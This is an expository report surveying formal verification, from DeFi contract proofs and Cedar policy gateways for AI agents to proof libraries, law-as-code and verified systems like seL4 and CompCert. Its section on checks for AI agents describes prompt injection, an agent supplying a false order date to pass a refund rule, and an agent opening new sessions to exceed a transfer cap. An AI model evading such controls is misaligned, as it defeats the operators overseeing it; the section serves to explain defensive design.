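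Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) names two other properties that would have exposed the flaw: swapping a token for another and back must never yield a profit, and no operation may reduce the value of a share. Certora also acknowledges that it had simplified the pool's arithmetic to make the proofs manageable, which can hide small rounding errors. Proving the right property for the simplified pool might therefore not have exposed the flaw. For Balancer's next version, Certora did prove that swapping back and forth yields no profit, but again only for a simplified pool, and it used tests for calculations too complex for its prover.

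Other safeguards failed too, including audits by several firms and rewards for finding bugs. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) reports that its auditors used random tests in 2021 to find similar rounding problems in an earlier version of the code, which did not contain this flaw. People could still intervene in some cases. Rekt's *Balancer*, from a site that covers such thefts, reports that emergency controls froze the newer pools within about 20 minutes of the first alert. Some older pools could no longer be paused because their creators had let that power expire after a set time. The operators of one affected blockchain stopped the entire network and reversed the damage there.

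Proof was one of several things that reassured Balancer's users, and many people trust their money to contracts that have no proof. Better contract proofs would not have prevented every large loss. Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) describes a theft in April 2026 in which the contract worked as designed. It released the money based on a message from a single outside computer, which the attacker had compromised.

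### Checks on AI agents

AI agents act through tool calls, which are requests for other software to do something, such as send a payment or look up a customer. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that the agent's language model can't be trusted to limit itself, because it makes mistakes and attackers can slip instructions into the text it reads. Asking a person to approve every action is slow, and people tire of it and stop paying attention. AWS therefore places a gateway between the agent and its tools to check each call against Cedar policies. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the service's full release in March.

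Suppose one of a shop's rules permits refunds under $500 and another forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old. An agent asks to refund $300 for an order placed 100 days ago. The gateway turns the call into a Cedar request that contains the user's identity, the name of the tool and the details of the call. This step follows fixed rules and needs no language model. Cedar finds that both of the shop's rules apply. A rule that forbids always overrides one that permits, so the gateway refuses the refund. It would also refuse if no rule applied.

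The proofs about the Lean model of Cedar cover how rules combine. They establish that a rule forbidding a request overrides any rule permitting it, that no request is allowed unless a rule permits it, and that the order of the rules doesn't matter. Disselkoen and colleagues explain that the Rust code that makes the decision is only tested against that model. The proofs also can't establish that the details in a request are true. In AWS's version of the refund rule, the agent supplies some of the inputs, including the order date. If it gives last week's date for an order from last year, the rule allows the refund. The customer's membership tier is safer because it comes from a login token that the language model can't change.

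The shop may write its rules in plain English and let a language model translate them into Cedar. Software then checks that the result refers to real tools and inputs, and a solver looks for rules that allow everything, allow nothing or contradict each other. In one of AWS's examples, a rule requires a customer to be both a gold member and a platinum member, although its writer meant either. The solver detects that no request can satisfy the rule.

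The automated checks can't detect a rule that looks sensible but means something other than what the shop intended. If the shop asks for a refund limit of $500 and the model writes $5,000, the rule is still valid, refers to real inputs and allows some refunds but not others. Proving the translation correct would require a formal statement of what the shop wanted, and the shop has only given an English sentence. So somebody has to read the Cedar version. Cedar's readability helps, as does the comparison tool, which can show, for example, that a new policy allows more discounts than the old one.

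AWS's Automated Reasoning checks apply the same approach to text, by testing whether a model's answers comply with an organisation's written policies. Amazon Science claims up to 99% accuracy for them. Logical deduction itself doesn't introduce errors, so any mistakes probably arise mainly when software translates ordinary language into logic. Since June 2026, the gateway's policies can also use the results of filters for harmful content and sensitive information (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026), but applying those results consistently doesn't make them correct.

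Any reliable check outside the agent can stop a forbidden refund, even a few lines of ordinary code with no proof behind them. The formal approach adds a way to find mistakes in large sets of rules before an agent runs into them. This is useful, but AWS has not published evidence that agents with formal checks cause less harm than agents with conventional checks.

Many of the rules people want for agents concern a series of actions, but Cedar evaluates only one request at a time. In late July 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to what the agent did earlier. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), Cedar's formal analysis tools cannot check policies that use this feature.

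Such rules are also easy to get wrong. Suppose a policy caps an agent's transfers at $5,000 by adding up completed transfers. If the agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment, none has been completed when the gateway checks them, so it allows all three and $6,000 leaves the account. The rule has to add up requests instead, so that the gateway refuses the third. Even the corrected rule applies only within a single session. *Temporal policies*, in AWS's official documentation, warns that the caller supplies the session's identifier and that a new session starts a new count. An agent that can open new sessions could therefore exceed the cap without breaking the rule.

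## Can machine-checked proofs become a shared public record?

No mathematician can check every result that new work builds on. Most rely on papers by people they know or on journals they trust, a situation that the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck". Machine-checked proofs could ease this bottleneck because anyone with a suitable computer can recheck them without knowing anything about who wrote them. If people published enough of these proofs in a common form, they could build on the work of strangers.

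A public record of a machine-checked proof consists of a statement, definitions, axioms and the proof itself. For the theorem that there are infinitely many prime numbers, the statement might be that for every whole number n there is a prime larger than n, and the definitions fix what "prime" and "larger" mean. If the author withholds any of the four parts, readers have to take something on trust.

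Even with a complete record, a newcomer still has to check the proof. Terence Tao's post *Palomar*, on the blog What's new, lists what a reader of a Lean proof has to check: that Lean accepts it, that the author has not added extra axioms, and that the formal statement matches the claim in ordinary language. The post announces a public registry, also called Palomar, meant to help with this. Its submission template puts the statement in a short file for people to read, separate from the proof, which may be enormous. A program then checks that the two match. Another file records who wrote the work, how much of it they automated and who reviewed it.

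### The QED Manifesto

In May 1994, researchers met at Argonne National Laboratory to consider whether a proof-checked encyclopedia of mathematics was desirable and feasible, as Pieper (1994) reported in *The QED Workshop*. *The QED Manifesto* (1994), an unsigned pamphlet, proposed a public-domain computer system that would hold all important mathematical knowledge and check every entry mechanically. Mathematicians could then build on a result without studying its details, and engineers could use the same material to model aircraft or chips. The manifesto estimated that 0.1% of mathematicians would be enough to build the system.

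The QED Manifesto assumes that mistakes will happen, so it calls for foundations that fit on a few pages and several independent programs to check the proofs. It also warns that no machine can guarantee that a formula means what its author intended, so experts in each field would have to agree on the definitions.

Thirteen years later, nobody had built the system. In *The QED manifesto revisited*, Wiedijk attributed this mainly to how few people worked on formal proofs. There was little incentive to do so, because a finished formalization mostly confirmed what mathematicians already believed and had no further use. Formal proofs also looked like program code, which put most mathematicians off. The software had limits too. Wiedijk chose four uncontroversial statements, from calculus, algebra, category theory and set theory, and found that none of the leading systems could express all four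 well.

Another problem was that libraries with many contributors were badly organised. Wikipedia was a sign that a solution might exist, but Wiedijk wanted to see one work for formal mathematics before believing in it.

### Mathlib and the Archive of Formal Proofs

Mathlib, the main mathematical library for Lean, comes closest to a shared public record of machine-checked proofs. It began in 2017. Within two years it had grown from 15,000 to 140,000 lines, with 73 contributors and 11 maintainers, according to *The Lean mathematical library* (2019). It now has more than 270,000 theorems by over 750 people.

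Contributors share one set of definitions, so theorems by people who have never met are compatible. Anyone can propose an addition, but a maintainer has to approve it, and the library still has to compile. The kernel checks the logic, so reviewers can focus on whether a definition is general enough or whether other people will be able to find a theorem. *Maintaining a Library of Formal Mathematics* (van Doorn and Ebner, 2020) argues that a library needs more than logical coherence. Programs called linters catch common faults before a person reviews the addition.

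Reviewers' time is scarce. In *Growing Mathlib*, Baanen, Ballard and colleagues (2025) describe tools for sorting new proposals so that maintainers are not overloaded. Alex Gerko gave $5 million in 2025 to support a new Mathlib Initiative, according to the *About* page of Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean.

The Archive of Formal Proofs, which serves the proof assistant Isabelle, works more like a journal. Editors review each submission, and an accepted entry remains a separate work under its authors' names. The Archive's maintainers keep entries working as Isabelle changes. Two entries may define the same idea differently, so somebody who wants to use both may first have to prove that the definitions agree. Wiedijk counted the Archive among the badly organised libraries for this reason. But keeping entries separate lets contributors publish without first agreeing on common definitions.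 Lean Pool, a newer archive for Lean, follows the same model and accepts finished projects by people or AI.

### Two very large contributions

Nobody designed either arrangement for contributions as large as those AI now produces. The Stacks Project is an open reference work on algebraic geometry and related subjects, started in 2005 by the Columbia mathematician Johan de Jong. Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, reports that AI agents at the start-up Axiom Math translated the project's roughly 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of Lean. In 2007, Wiedijk had estimated that formalizing undergraduate mathematics alone would take more than a hundred person-years. Axiom's Ashvin Swaminathan says algebraic geometry had been a "huge black hole" in formal mathematics before the translation, because people who wanted to check new results in Lean had so little to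 build on.

The second contribution was a single proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The hypothesis concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, which are closely related to how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof, found with the company's AI model Claude. It has about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day.

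According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), two comparison tools found that the proof's statement of the Riemann hypothesis is identical to the one already in Mathlib. Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log confirming that the five main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. Dozens of people compiled the files without finding an error, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that somebody also rebuilt the project on a machine with no network connection and got an identical proof file of 61.5 billion bytes.

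### Relying on a proof that nobody has read

A person reading 200 lines an hour would need nearly fifty working years to read the Riemann proof, but nobody has to, because Lean's kernel has accepted it. Human referees usually concentrate on the main ideas and trust the author with the routine parts, whereas the kernel checks every line equally strictly. The kernel could have a bug, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers have written versions of it in several languages, which are unlikely to all have the same bug.

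Mathematicians had relied on a machine check in a similar way before AI wrote the proofs. In 2020, Peter Scholze asked for a formal check of one of his own theorems, which he still had doubts about. A team led by Johan Commelin verified it. *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* notes that the team did this, and even simplified the proof, without fully understanding it.

A proof that nobody understands can still be useful. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis. If one of them is formalized in Lean and uses Mathlib's version of the hypothesis, its author can now replace the assumption with Alpöge's theorem, and the kernel will confirm that the theorem matches the assumption.

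The proof does not yet provide an explanation. Alpöge admits to not understanding all of it, and Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto says that no human does. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published a draft guide to the methods. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for the problem, still listed it as unsolved on 22 November. The institute will consider an award only after a solution has been published, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it.

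Some mathematicians think explanation matters most. In *Slopocalypse*, Peter Woit of Columbia University attacks OpenAI for releasing more than 700 AI-written papers in a disorganised mess, and argues that solving problems is only a stand-in for new understanding. He also asks whether readers can trust the papers supposedly verified in Lean. A complete record lets a sceptic repeat the check, but it does not make the paper more enlightening.

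### Why definitions still need readers

Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis is short. It applies to every complex number s except 1. If ζ(s) = 0, and s is not one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then

the real part of s is 1/2.

Suppose somebody had defined ζ(s) as 1 for every s. The condition "if ζ(s) = 0" would never hold, so the statement would automatically be true, and Lean would accept a proof a few lines long. A reader who looked only at the statement would see nothing wrong, because the fault is in the definition of ζ.

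There are good reasons to trust the real definition. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the formal statement more than a year before Alpöge's proof appeared, so nobody could have shaped the statement to suit the proof. Mathlib also contains known facts about the function, such as ζ(2) = π²/6, which would be false if the function were 1 everywhere.

Most of Alpöge's 17 million lines need no such scrutiny. The final statement uses only Mathlib's definitions, so a badly chosen definition elsewhere in the files could at worst have made the proof fail. The Stacks formalization needs much more scrutiny, because people will want to build on its definitions. If one of them differs slightly from the book's, every theorem about it may be valid in Lean and still mislead a geometer who uses it. So someone has to compare the Lean definitions with a reference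 work of more than 7,000 pages.

Building a shared record of machine-checked proofs is difficult partly because definitions rest on other definitions. Hartnett's *The Effort to Build the Mathematical Library of the Future* describes how three mathematicians had to combine more than 3,000 other definitions to define a single modern object, the perfectoid space, in Lean. Experts also have to judge whether a definition is convenient to use and general enough, according to SLMath's *Building the Mathematical Library of the Future*, which sets out plans for a 2027 research programme on the subject.

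Tau Ceti, an experimental library launched in July 2026, is built on the assumption that AI-written definitions are initially untrustworthy. People decide what the library should cover, and AI writes all the code. Other AI systems review the code under rules written by people, checking for mistranslated or empty statements. The organisers expect trust in a definition to grow as contributors use it to prove more theorems and connect it to other parts of mathematics. This approach is reasonable, but a theorem can expose a faulty definition only if the fault affects that theorem.

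### Who may change a shared definition?

Suppose a library defines the natural numbers as 1, 2, 3 and so on, and its maintainers decide to include 0. The theorem that n/n = 1 for every natural number n is now false for 0, so its proof breaks and the author has to add a condition. This is a nuisance, but it's visible. The theorem that there is a smallest natural number still holds, and its proof may still pass, but that number is now 0, and anyone who relied on its being 1 may get no warning.

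Mathlib's maintainers decide whether to accept such a change. Baanen and colleagues describe a deprecation system that gives people who depend on the library time to adapt before something they use disappears. This works well when a theorem is renamed, but when an existing name gets a new meaning, somebody has to tell users what has changed.

Tau Ceti always follows Mathlib's design decisions. Every hour, a program looks for a recent version of Mathlib that works, and agents repair whatever the update has broken. People who build on Tau Ceti are told to use a fixed, tagged version, so changes reach them only when they decide to update.

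Two projects fixed to different versions of Mathlib cannot easily be combined, which matters more as projects grow. Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, over five times as many as Mathlib, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London considers such AI output robust enough to build on, but somebody will have to pay for the agents that keep it up to date.

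### Computer science

Computer scientists could share definitions in the same way. CSLib, a project announced in August 2025, is meant to become "a Mathlib for computer science" (de Moura, 2026, *Why Lean?*). A proof that a program is fast depends on a definition of a step of computation, and a proof that an encryption scheme is secure depends on a definition of what an attacker can do. If each project writes its own definitions, reviewers have to start again every time. A project to verify the Signal messaging protocol in Lean already plans to draw on both Mathlib and CSLib.

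Agreement on definitions may be harder to reach in computing than in mathematics. Everyone means much the same thing by a prime number, but the C language alone has many incompatible formal definitions. It also matters who chooses the definitions. Five of the six members Lean FRO lists on CSLib's steering committee have ties to Amazon or Google DeepMind. They bring expertise and money, but their involvement could also give two companies a large say in definitions that other people rely on.

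### Law written as code

Tax and benefits laws define terms such as income and set out the conditions and exceptions that determine what each person owes or receives. Officials usually use software to calculate these amounts, and the software may not follow the law. Mehta mentions that researchers in France have used formal verification to catch bugs in software that calculates family benefits.

Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko introduced the programming language Catala for such laws in 2021. Lawyers and programmers go through a statute together and write each piece of code next to the passage it translates. Applying this method to French family benefits uncovered a bug in the official implementation. The designers also proved, in the F\* proof assistant, that the main steps of translating Catala into ordinary code preserve its meaning. No proof can show that the Catala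 version matches the French text, so the lawyers have to check that by reading.

Catala is built around general rules and exceptions because statutes are too. France halves its basic family allowance above one income ceiling and quarters it above a higher one. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the allowance is €150 a month and the ceilings are €75,000 and €100,000 a year. A family with an income of €120,000 is above both ceilings and should get €37.50, but a careless program might test the lower ceiling first and pay €75. If two exceptions apply and neither has priority, a Catala program reports a conflict instead of picking one, so somebody has to go back to the law and decide.

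Once they have done so, the record can establish what follows from the rules. A family with two children and an income of €80,000 gets €75 a month, and the family can run the same code as the benefits office and trace each step to the statute. But running the code doesn't show whether the family earned €80,000, and it can't resolve every question of interpretation. French law pays the benefit to whoever has "effective and permanent" charge of a child. When separated parents disagree about who that is, an official or a judge has to decide before the calculation can start.

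A machine-checked proof also cannot establish that the rules are fair. In the example, a family that earns €75,001 instead of €75,000 loses €900 a year. The real French rules include a supplement that softens this drop. Software can find every such drop, but whether to keep them is a political choice.

Outsiders also need the means to repeat a check, as the case of French income tax shows. The tax authority calculates the tax with code written in its own language, which dates from 1990. Merigoux, Protzenko and Raphaël Monat defined a formal semantics for this language and wrote a new compiler, which they tested against the authority's own examples. Those examples were private, so other people could not repeat the test.

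Changing a shared definition also needs more care in law than in mathematics. Parliament defines income for tax purposes, and family benefits use the same definition, so an amendment meant for one can alter the other. A mathematician might simply move to the latest version, but a benefits office must keep earlier versions too, because if a family appeals against a decision from two years ago, the office has to run the rules that applied then.

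## Which verified components exist, and what do their guarantees cover?

A few low-level programs are verified thoroughly enough for other people to build on. The best known are the seL4 microkernel; CompCert, a compiler that turns C programs into machine code; HACL\* and EverCrypt, two related cryptographic libraries; and the Nitro Isolation Engine, which Amazon uses to prevent cloud customers from accessing each other's data.

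| Component | What the proof establishes | What users still have to trust | Size and effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009 proof) | The C code does only what the specification allows | C compiler, assembly code, start-up code, hardware | 8,700 lines of C, about 200,000 lines of proof, 20 person-years |
| CompCert | The compiled program behaves as its C source allows | Preprocessor, some early translation steps, assembler, linker | 15 compilation steps, each with its own proof; several person-years |
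| HACL\* and EverCrypt | The code computes the standard's function, is memory safe and does not branch on secrets | Verifier, translation to C, C compiler, processor model | First HACL\* release: about 7,000 lines of C from about 23,000 lines of source and proof |
| Nitro Isolation Engine | Core operations follow the specification, and virtual machines cannot read or alter each other's private data | Rust compiler, hardware, operations not yet verified | About 330,000 lines of models and proofs |

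### The seL4 kernel

seL4's developers wrote an abstract specification of what each request to the kernel must do, and proved that the C code refines it. Refinement means that the specification allows everything the code can do. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, describe a proof in two stages, with a more detailed specification in the middle that already contains the data structures and algorithms of the final program. The C code refines the detailed specification, which refines the abstract one, so the C code refines the abstract one too.

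At each stage, the team defined which states of the more detailed version correspond to which states of the simpler one. They then proved that whenever two states correspond and the detailed version takes a step, the simpler version can take a step that restores the correspondence. By induction, the two versions stay matched however long the system runs. The model lets user programs do anything to their own memory, so the theorem covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones. The theorem implies that the kernel never crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop, as long as the assumptions hold.

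Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic could say the proof shows only that the code has exactly the same bugs as the specification. They reply that, when both are written in the same notation, the abstract specification is a third the size of the C code and much easier to reason about.

Published figures for the seL4 project differ because they cover different parts of the work. Of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C, 7,500 are verified and 1,200 are start-up code without a proof. The proofs of the two stages come to about 165,000 lines, and the usual figure of 200,000 also includes libraries, frameworks and automatically generated proofs. The proof alone took 20 person-years, of which 9 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse and 11 into work specific to seL4. Designing and writing the kernel took another 2.2 person-years.

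Trustworthy Systems gives a total of about 25 person-years, including documentation. Part of the difference is that NICTA (2009), the research institute behind the project, lists 22 person-years for the proof in its slides instead of 20. The team expected a second kernel of the same kind to need only 6 person-years of proof.

The NICTA slides also report that testing had found 16 bugs, and that verification then exposed 160 in the C code and about 300 more in the design and the specification.

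The 2009 proof did not establish that a kernel following the specification would protect data. Later proofs added integrity (a program cannot change data without permission), confidentiality (it cannot learn data without permission) and availability (it cannot take away another program's resources). The team also proved that the machine code matches the C code, and verified a program that sets up access rights when the system starts. In *seL4*, Heiser (2026) puts the total length of the proofs at well over a million lines.

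Not every version of seL4 has all of these proofs. For each type of processor, the table shows the version with the most complete proofs, based on the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* and newer announcements.

| Processor | Follows the specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Machine code matches C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
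| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes | No | No | No |

A small change in the kernel's settings can leave it without some of the proofs. On 32-bit Arm, for instance, the version that supports virtual machines has only the first proof. All the proofs assume that the kernel runs on a single processor core, although most modern chips have several. The confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm dates from 2026. So does a proof that a version for real-time systems, such as cars, follows its specification on RISC-V.

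The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, but that the developers have found defects in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware. The foundation promotes seL4, so it isn't a neutral source, but it is open about the defects in unverified code. According to its *seL4 News*, version 17.0.0 fixed security-relevant faults outside the scope of the proofs, several of which Anthropic had reported.

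### CompCert

seL4's original theorem is about one program. CompCert's is about every program the compiler accepts. If CompCert turns a source program into machine-level code without reporting an error, the code's observable behaviour must be one that the source allows, or an improvement on it. An improvement is possible where the source contains an error such as division by zero, after which the C standard allows anything to happen. Observable behaviour includes input, output and whether the program stops, but not how long it takes or how much memory it uses.

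A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy CompCert's correctness theorem, so the proof alone doesn't show that CompCert is useful. In practice, CompCert accepts almost all of standard C. According to its manual, the code it produces runs about 10% slower than code from GCC, a widely used free compiler, at GCC's first level of optimisation.

Compilation takes 15 steps, and the developers proved that each one preserves the program's meaning. The proofs cover about 90% of the compiler's algorithms, including every optimisation. They do not cover the preprocessor, which assembles the source text before compilation, or some early simplifications of the program. They also exclude the assembler and linker, the separate tools that produce the executable file.

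Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested how much difference this makes. Their tool, Csmith, generated random C programs that each printed a number summarising the final values of their variables. The team compiled each program with several compilers and compared the numbers printed. If one compiler's number differed from the majority, that compiler was probably wrong. The method needs programs with only one correct result, so Csmith had to avoid 191 kinds of operation that the C standard leaves undefined, and any dependence on 52 choices that the standard leaves to the compiler.

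Over three years, the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to 11 development teams, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

CompCert also miscompiled some programs at first. In one test, a function compared −1 with an expression whose value is always 0 or 1. The function should have returned 1, for "true", but it returned 0 when compiled with CompCert. This bug and five similar ones were in the unverified code that prepares a program for the first proved step.

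Two further bugs came from a gap in the processor model. CompCert produced a PowerPC instruction that moved a memory pointer by −44,432, but the instruction stores this number in 16 bits, so it cannot go below −32,768. The model omitted this limit. The assembler rejected the instruction, so no wrong program resulted.

CompCert's main developer then extended the proofs to more of the early steps. Yang and colleagues tested the new version for about six years of processor time and found no wrong code. They never found a bug in CompCert's middle stages, where most optimisation happens, although they had found bugs in those stages in all the other compilers they tested.

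Even six years of processor time spent on testing cannot establish that a compiler is free of bugs. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) point out that other methods found many more bugs in GCC and LLVM after Csmith had stopped finding new ones. Still, the location of CompCert's bugs is good evidence for the value of its proofs, since Csmith found faults in the optimisers of every other compiler tested but not in CompCert's.

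### HACL\* and EverCrypt

Cryptographic code suits verification because published standards define precisely what it must compute. The developers of HACL\* write each algorithm in F\*, a language with a built-in verifier, and prove that it matches a short specification based on the standard. Another tool translates the F\* code into C. EverCrypt combines this C code with faster assembly code for particular processors and selects the best version for the machine it is running on. Every version of an algorithm meets the same specification, so a program that calls EverCrypt gets the same result whichever version runs.

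The proofs also show that the code's sequence of instructions and the memory addresses it uses do not depend on secret data. This blocks a common attack in which an attacker works out a key from how long a calculation takes. An ordinary C compiler can undo this protection by turning harmless code into code that branches on a secret. CompCert's basic theorem does not rule this out, because it does not cover running time.

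The proofs also do not establish that the algorithms are secure. HACL\* would still compute a cipher correctly even if a mathematician found a way to break it.

Galois credits HACL\* with showing that verified cryptography can be fast enough for practical use. Firefox includes some HACL\* code, and in 2025 Python adopted HACL\* for its standard library's hash functions.

### Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine

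Cloud companies run several customers' virtual machines on one physical computer. A program called a hypervisor keeps them apart, and a fault in it could expose one customer's data to another. AWS put the code that controls access to customers' data into a small Rust program, the Nitro Isolation Engine, rather than try to verify its whole hypervisor. The rest of the hypervisor can reach that data only through this program. Saidi reports in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the program now runs on all of AWS's cloud servers that use its Graviton5 processor.

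The confidentiality proof compares two imaginary runs of the system that differ only in a secret number held by a customer's virtual machine, such as 5 in one run and 8 in the other. An outside observer must see the same thing in both runs, unless the customer's machine releases information in a permitted way. The integrity proof shows that operations on one virtual machine do not change the private data of another.

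*Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, December 2025) reported about 260,000 lines of models and proofs. By the following year, Chong, Dockins and colleagues counted about 330,000. They write that the system behaves as specified for "all operations", but their list of what the proofs cover is shorter. It includes managing virtual machines and their power, and some of the error handling. It does not yet include managing attached devices or handling virtual interrupts, which are signals that notify a virtual machine of an event it needs to handle.

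The proof also depends on a specification of the Graviton5 processor and on the Rust compiler. Saidi writes that AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and the proofs. Customers who cannot inspect them have to trust AWS that the theorem holds and means what AWS says it does.

### How guarantees combine

People who build on verified components usually want a guarantee about the whole system. The simplest case combines a proof about a C program with a proof about the compiler. Let Σ be the set of acceptable behaviours, and write B(P) for the set of all behaviours that program P can have. The proof about the program establishes that

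B(source) ⊆ Σ,

which means that everything the source program can do is acceptable. Leaving aside programs with undefined behaviour, the compiler's theorem establishes that

B(binary) ⊆ B(source).

Together they imply that B(binary) ⊆ Σ, so the machine code is acceptable too.

This works only if B(source) is the same set in both proofs, which depends on the semantics of C that each proof uses. Suppose a program calculates f() + g(), where f prints the letter A and g prints the letter B. The C standard does not fix which function runs first. If a verification tool uses a semantics in which f always runs first, it can prove that the program prints AB. A compiler verified against a semantics in which either order is allowed may run g first, so the compiled program can print BA even though both theorems are true.

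The two semantics don't have to be identical, but somebody has to prove a connection between them. If B₁ is the set of behaviours under the verifier's semantics and B₂ the set under the compiler's, it is enough to prove that

B₂(source) ⊆ B₁(source).

In the example, this proof would fail, because BA belongs to B₂ but not to B₁. The failure would reveal the mismatch before anyone relied on the combined guarantee.

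The Verified Software Toolchain, a system for proving C programs correct, avoids the problem by building on CompCert's own semantics. seL4's developers instead compile the kernel with GCC, which is unverified, and then use separate tools to prove that the resulting machine code matches the C semantics used in the kernel proof. Heiser explains on his blog, microkerneldude, that this deals with a buggy or compromised compiler as well as with differing interpretations of C. The result covers only that machine code, so the developers have to rerun the tools whenever they recompile.

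Guarantees can also pass from a specification to the code that refines it. If every behaviour the specification allows preserves integrity, so does every behaviour of the code. Secrecy, however, may not carry over. Suppose a specification lets the kernel answer a certain request with any number. Code that always answers with another user's PIN refines this specification, because a PIN is a number, but it leaks the secret. Klein and colleagues warn that some security properties do not carry over from specification to code.

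Many real programs combine verified and unverified parts. CompCert's guarantee covers only programs that it has compiled as a whole, so a developer who links in a library compiled with GCC loses the guarantee. *Trust boundary and review guide*, from a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of a venture capital firm, describes a similar problem with verified machine code for arithmetic. A programmer who inserts such code into a larger program has to tell the compiler which of the processor's registers it overwrites. If the programmer leaves one out, the compiler may assume that the register still holds its old value, and the surrounding program can go wrong even though the arithmetic is correct.

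### Bugs around three verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) looked for such problems in three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In each, several servers keep copies of the same data and must stay consistent even if messages are lost or machines crash. The rules for doing this, known as protocols, are notoriously hard to implement correctly.

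The team read the code and specifications, and tested the systems with a tool that duplicated messages, reordered them and interrupted writes to disk. They also checked each system for bugs found in the others or in unverified systems. In more than eight months, they found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols.

| Where the bugs were | Number |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network and disk | 11 |
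| Specifications | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 |

Most of the 11 connection bugs came from wrong assumptions about the operating system. Verdi relied on a single network read returning a whole request, and crashed if only part had arrived. It also erased its old backup before safely writing the new one, so a crash in between destroyed data. Chapar relied on the network being reliable but sent its updates by a method that can lose or duplicate them.

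One of the 11 bugs affected code generated from the verified program itself, because the proof did not cover memory use. If a Verdi server recovered after falling more than 500,000 requests behind, a function on the lead server ran out of stack memory and crashed.

IronFleet had no connection bugs and the fewest unverified parts. But its specification did not require the servers to carry out each request exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off the code that discards duplicate requests, and the altered program still passed verification. In a bank, a program like that could pay out twice for a single request. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider exactly-once execution part of the property they had set out to prove. That is a fair reply, but a user who did not read the specification closely could easily have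 expected more than it promised.

Two of the three bugs in the verification tools were more alarming, because they could make the tools report success for incorrect programs.

The study is small, and experimental systems may be less polished than commercial ones. The location of the bugs is still informative, because the same team's review of known bugs in mature unverified systems turned up many protocol errors. Proof seems to have removed the kind of fault that is hardest to find by testing. The remaining faults were mostly easier to test for, and a set of tests the team built to target the places where the proofs' coverage ends detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

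### Software without a verified component

No mainstream operating system has a proof like seL4's for the whole system. These systems contain tens of millions of lines of code, and according to Heiser, verification effort grows with the square of the specification's length. A specification ten times as long would therefore take about a hundred times the work. Splitting it into ten independent parts of equal size would reduce that to ten times the work, but the parts of an operating system usually depend on each other. Web browsers, large databases and graphics drivers have no comparable proof either.

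seL4 itself provides no file system, network software or device drivers, so anyone who uses it has to add them. Heiser calls it "the assembly language of OSes", and reports that most successful users have worked with its creators or hired several graduates of their university. Companies have nonetheless put it into products, including electric cars from the Chinese manufacturer NIO.

LionsOS, an open-source system from Heiser's university, supplies many of the missing parts in small modules. Its driver for one network device has 569 lines, while the Linux driver for the same device has 4,775. Most of its modules have no proof yet, though early experiments suggest that automatic tools could verify them. Developers can also run an unmodified Linux driver inside a virtual machine, where seL4 stops a faulty driver from damaging the rest of the system. The driver itself can still fail, so Heiser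 advises against using such drivers for safety-critical devices.

Nearly every program in a language uses its standard library, which makes standard libraries attractive targets for proof. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* describes an open contest, run by the Rust Foundation, that pays people to verify particular parts of Rust's library. Each challenge specifies the code to verify, the assumptions allowed and what counts as success. The contest has not yet covered the whole library. AI agents have begun to write proofs about existing libraries, which could extend coverage much faster than a contest among human experts.

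## How much of the work of proving can AI now do?

AI systems can now prove nearly every statement in several standard benchmarks about small programs. They do much worse on short programs that include the details of real machine arithmetic and memory. In a 2026 trial on software projects with several parts, the best system left more than a third unfinished.

### How an AI prover works

*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, a system developed at Amazon. EasyProver starts from a Lean file that contains a program, some definitions and a theorem with no proof. It uses Fable 5, a general-purpose language model from Anthropic that the team did not train further.

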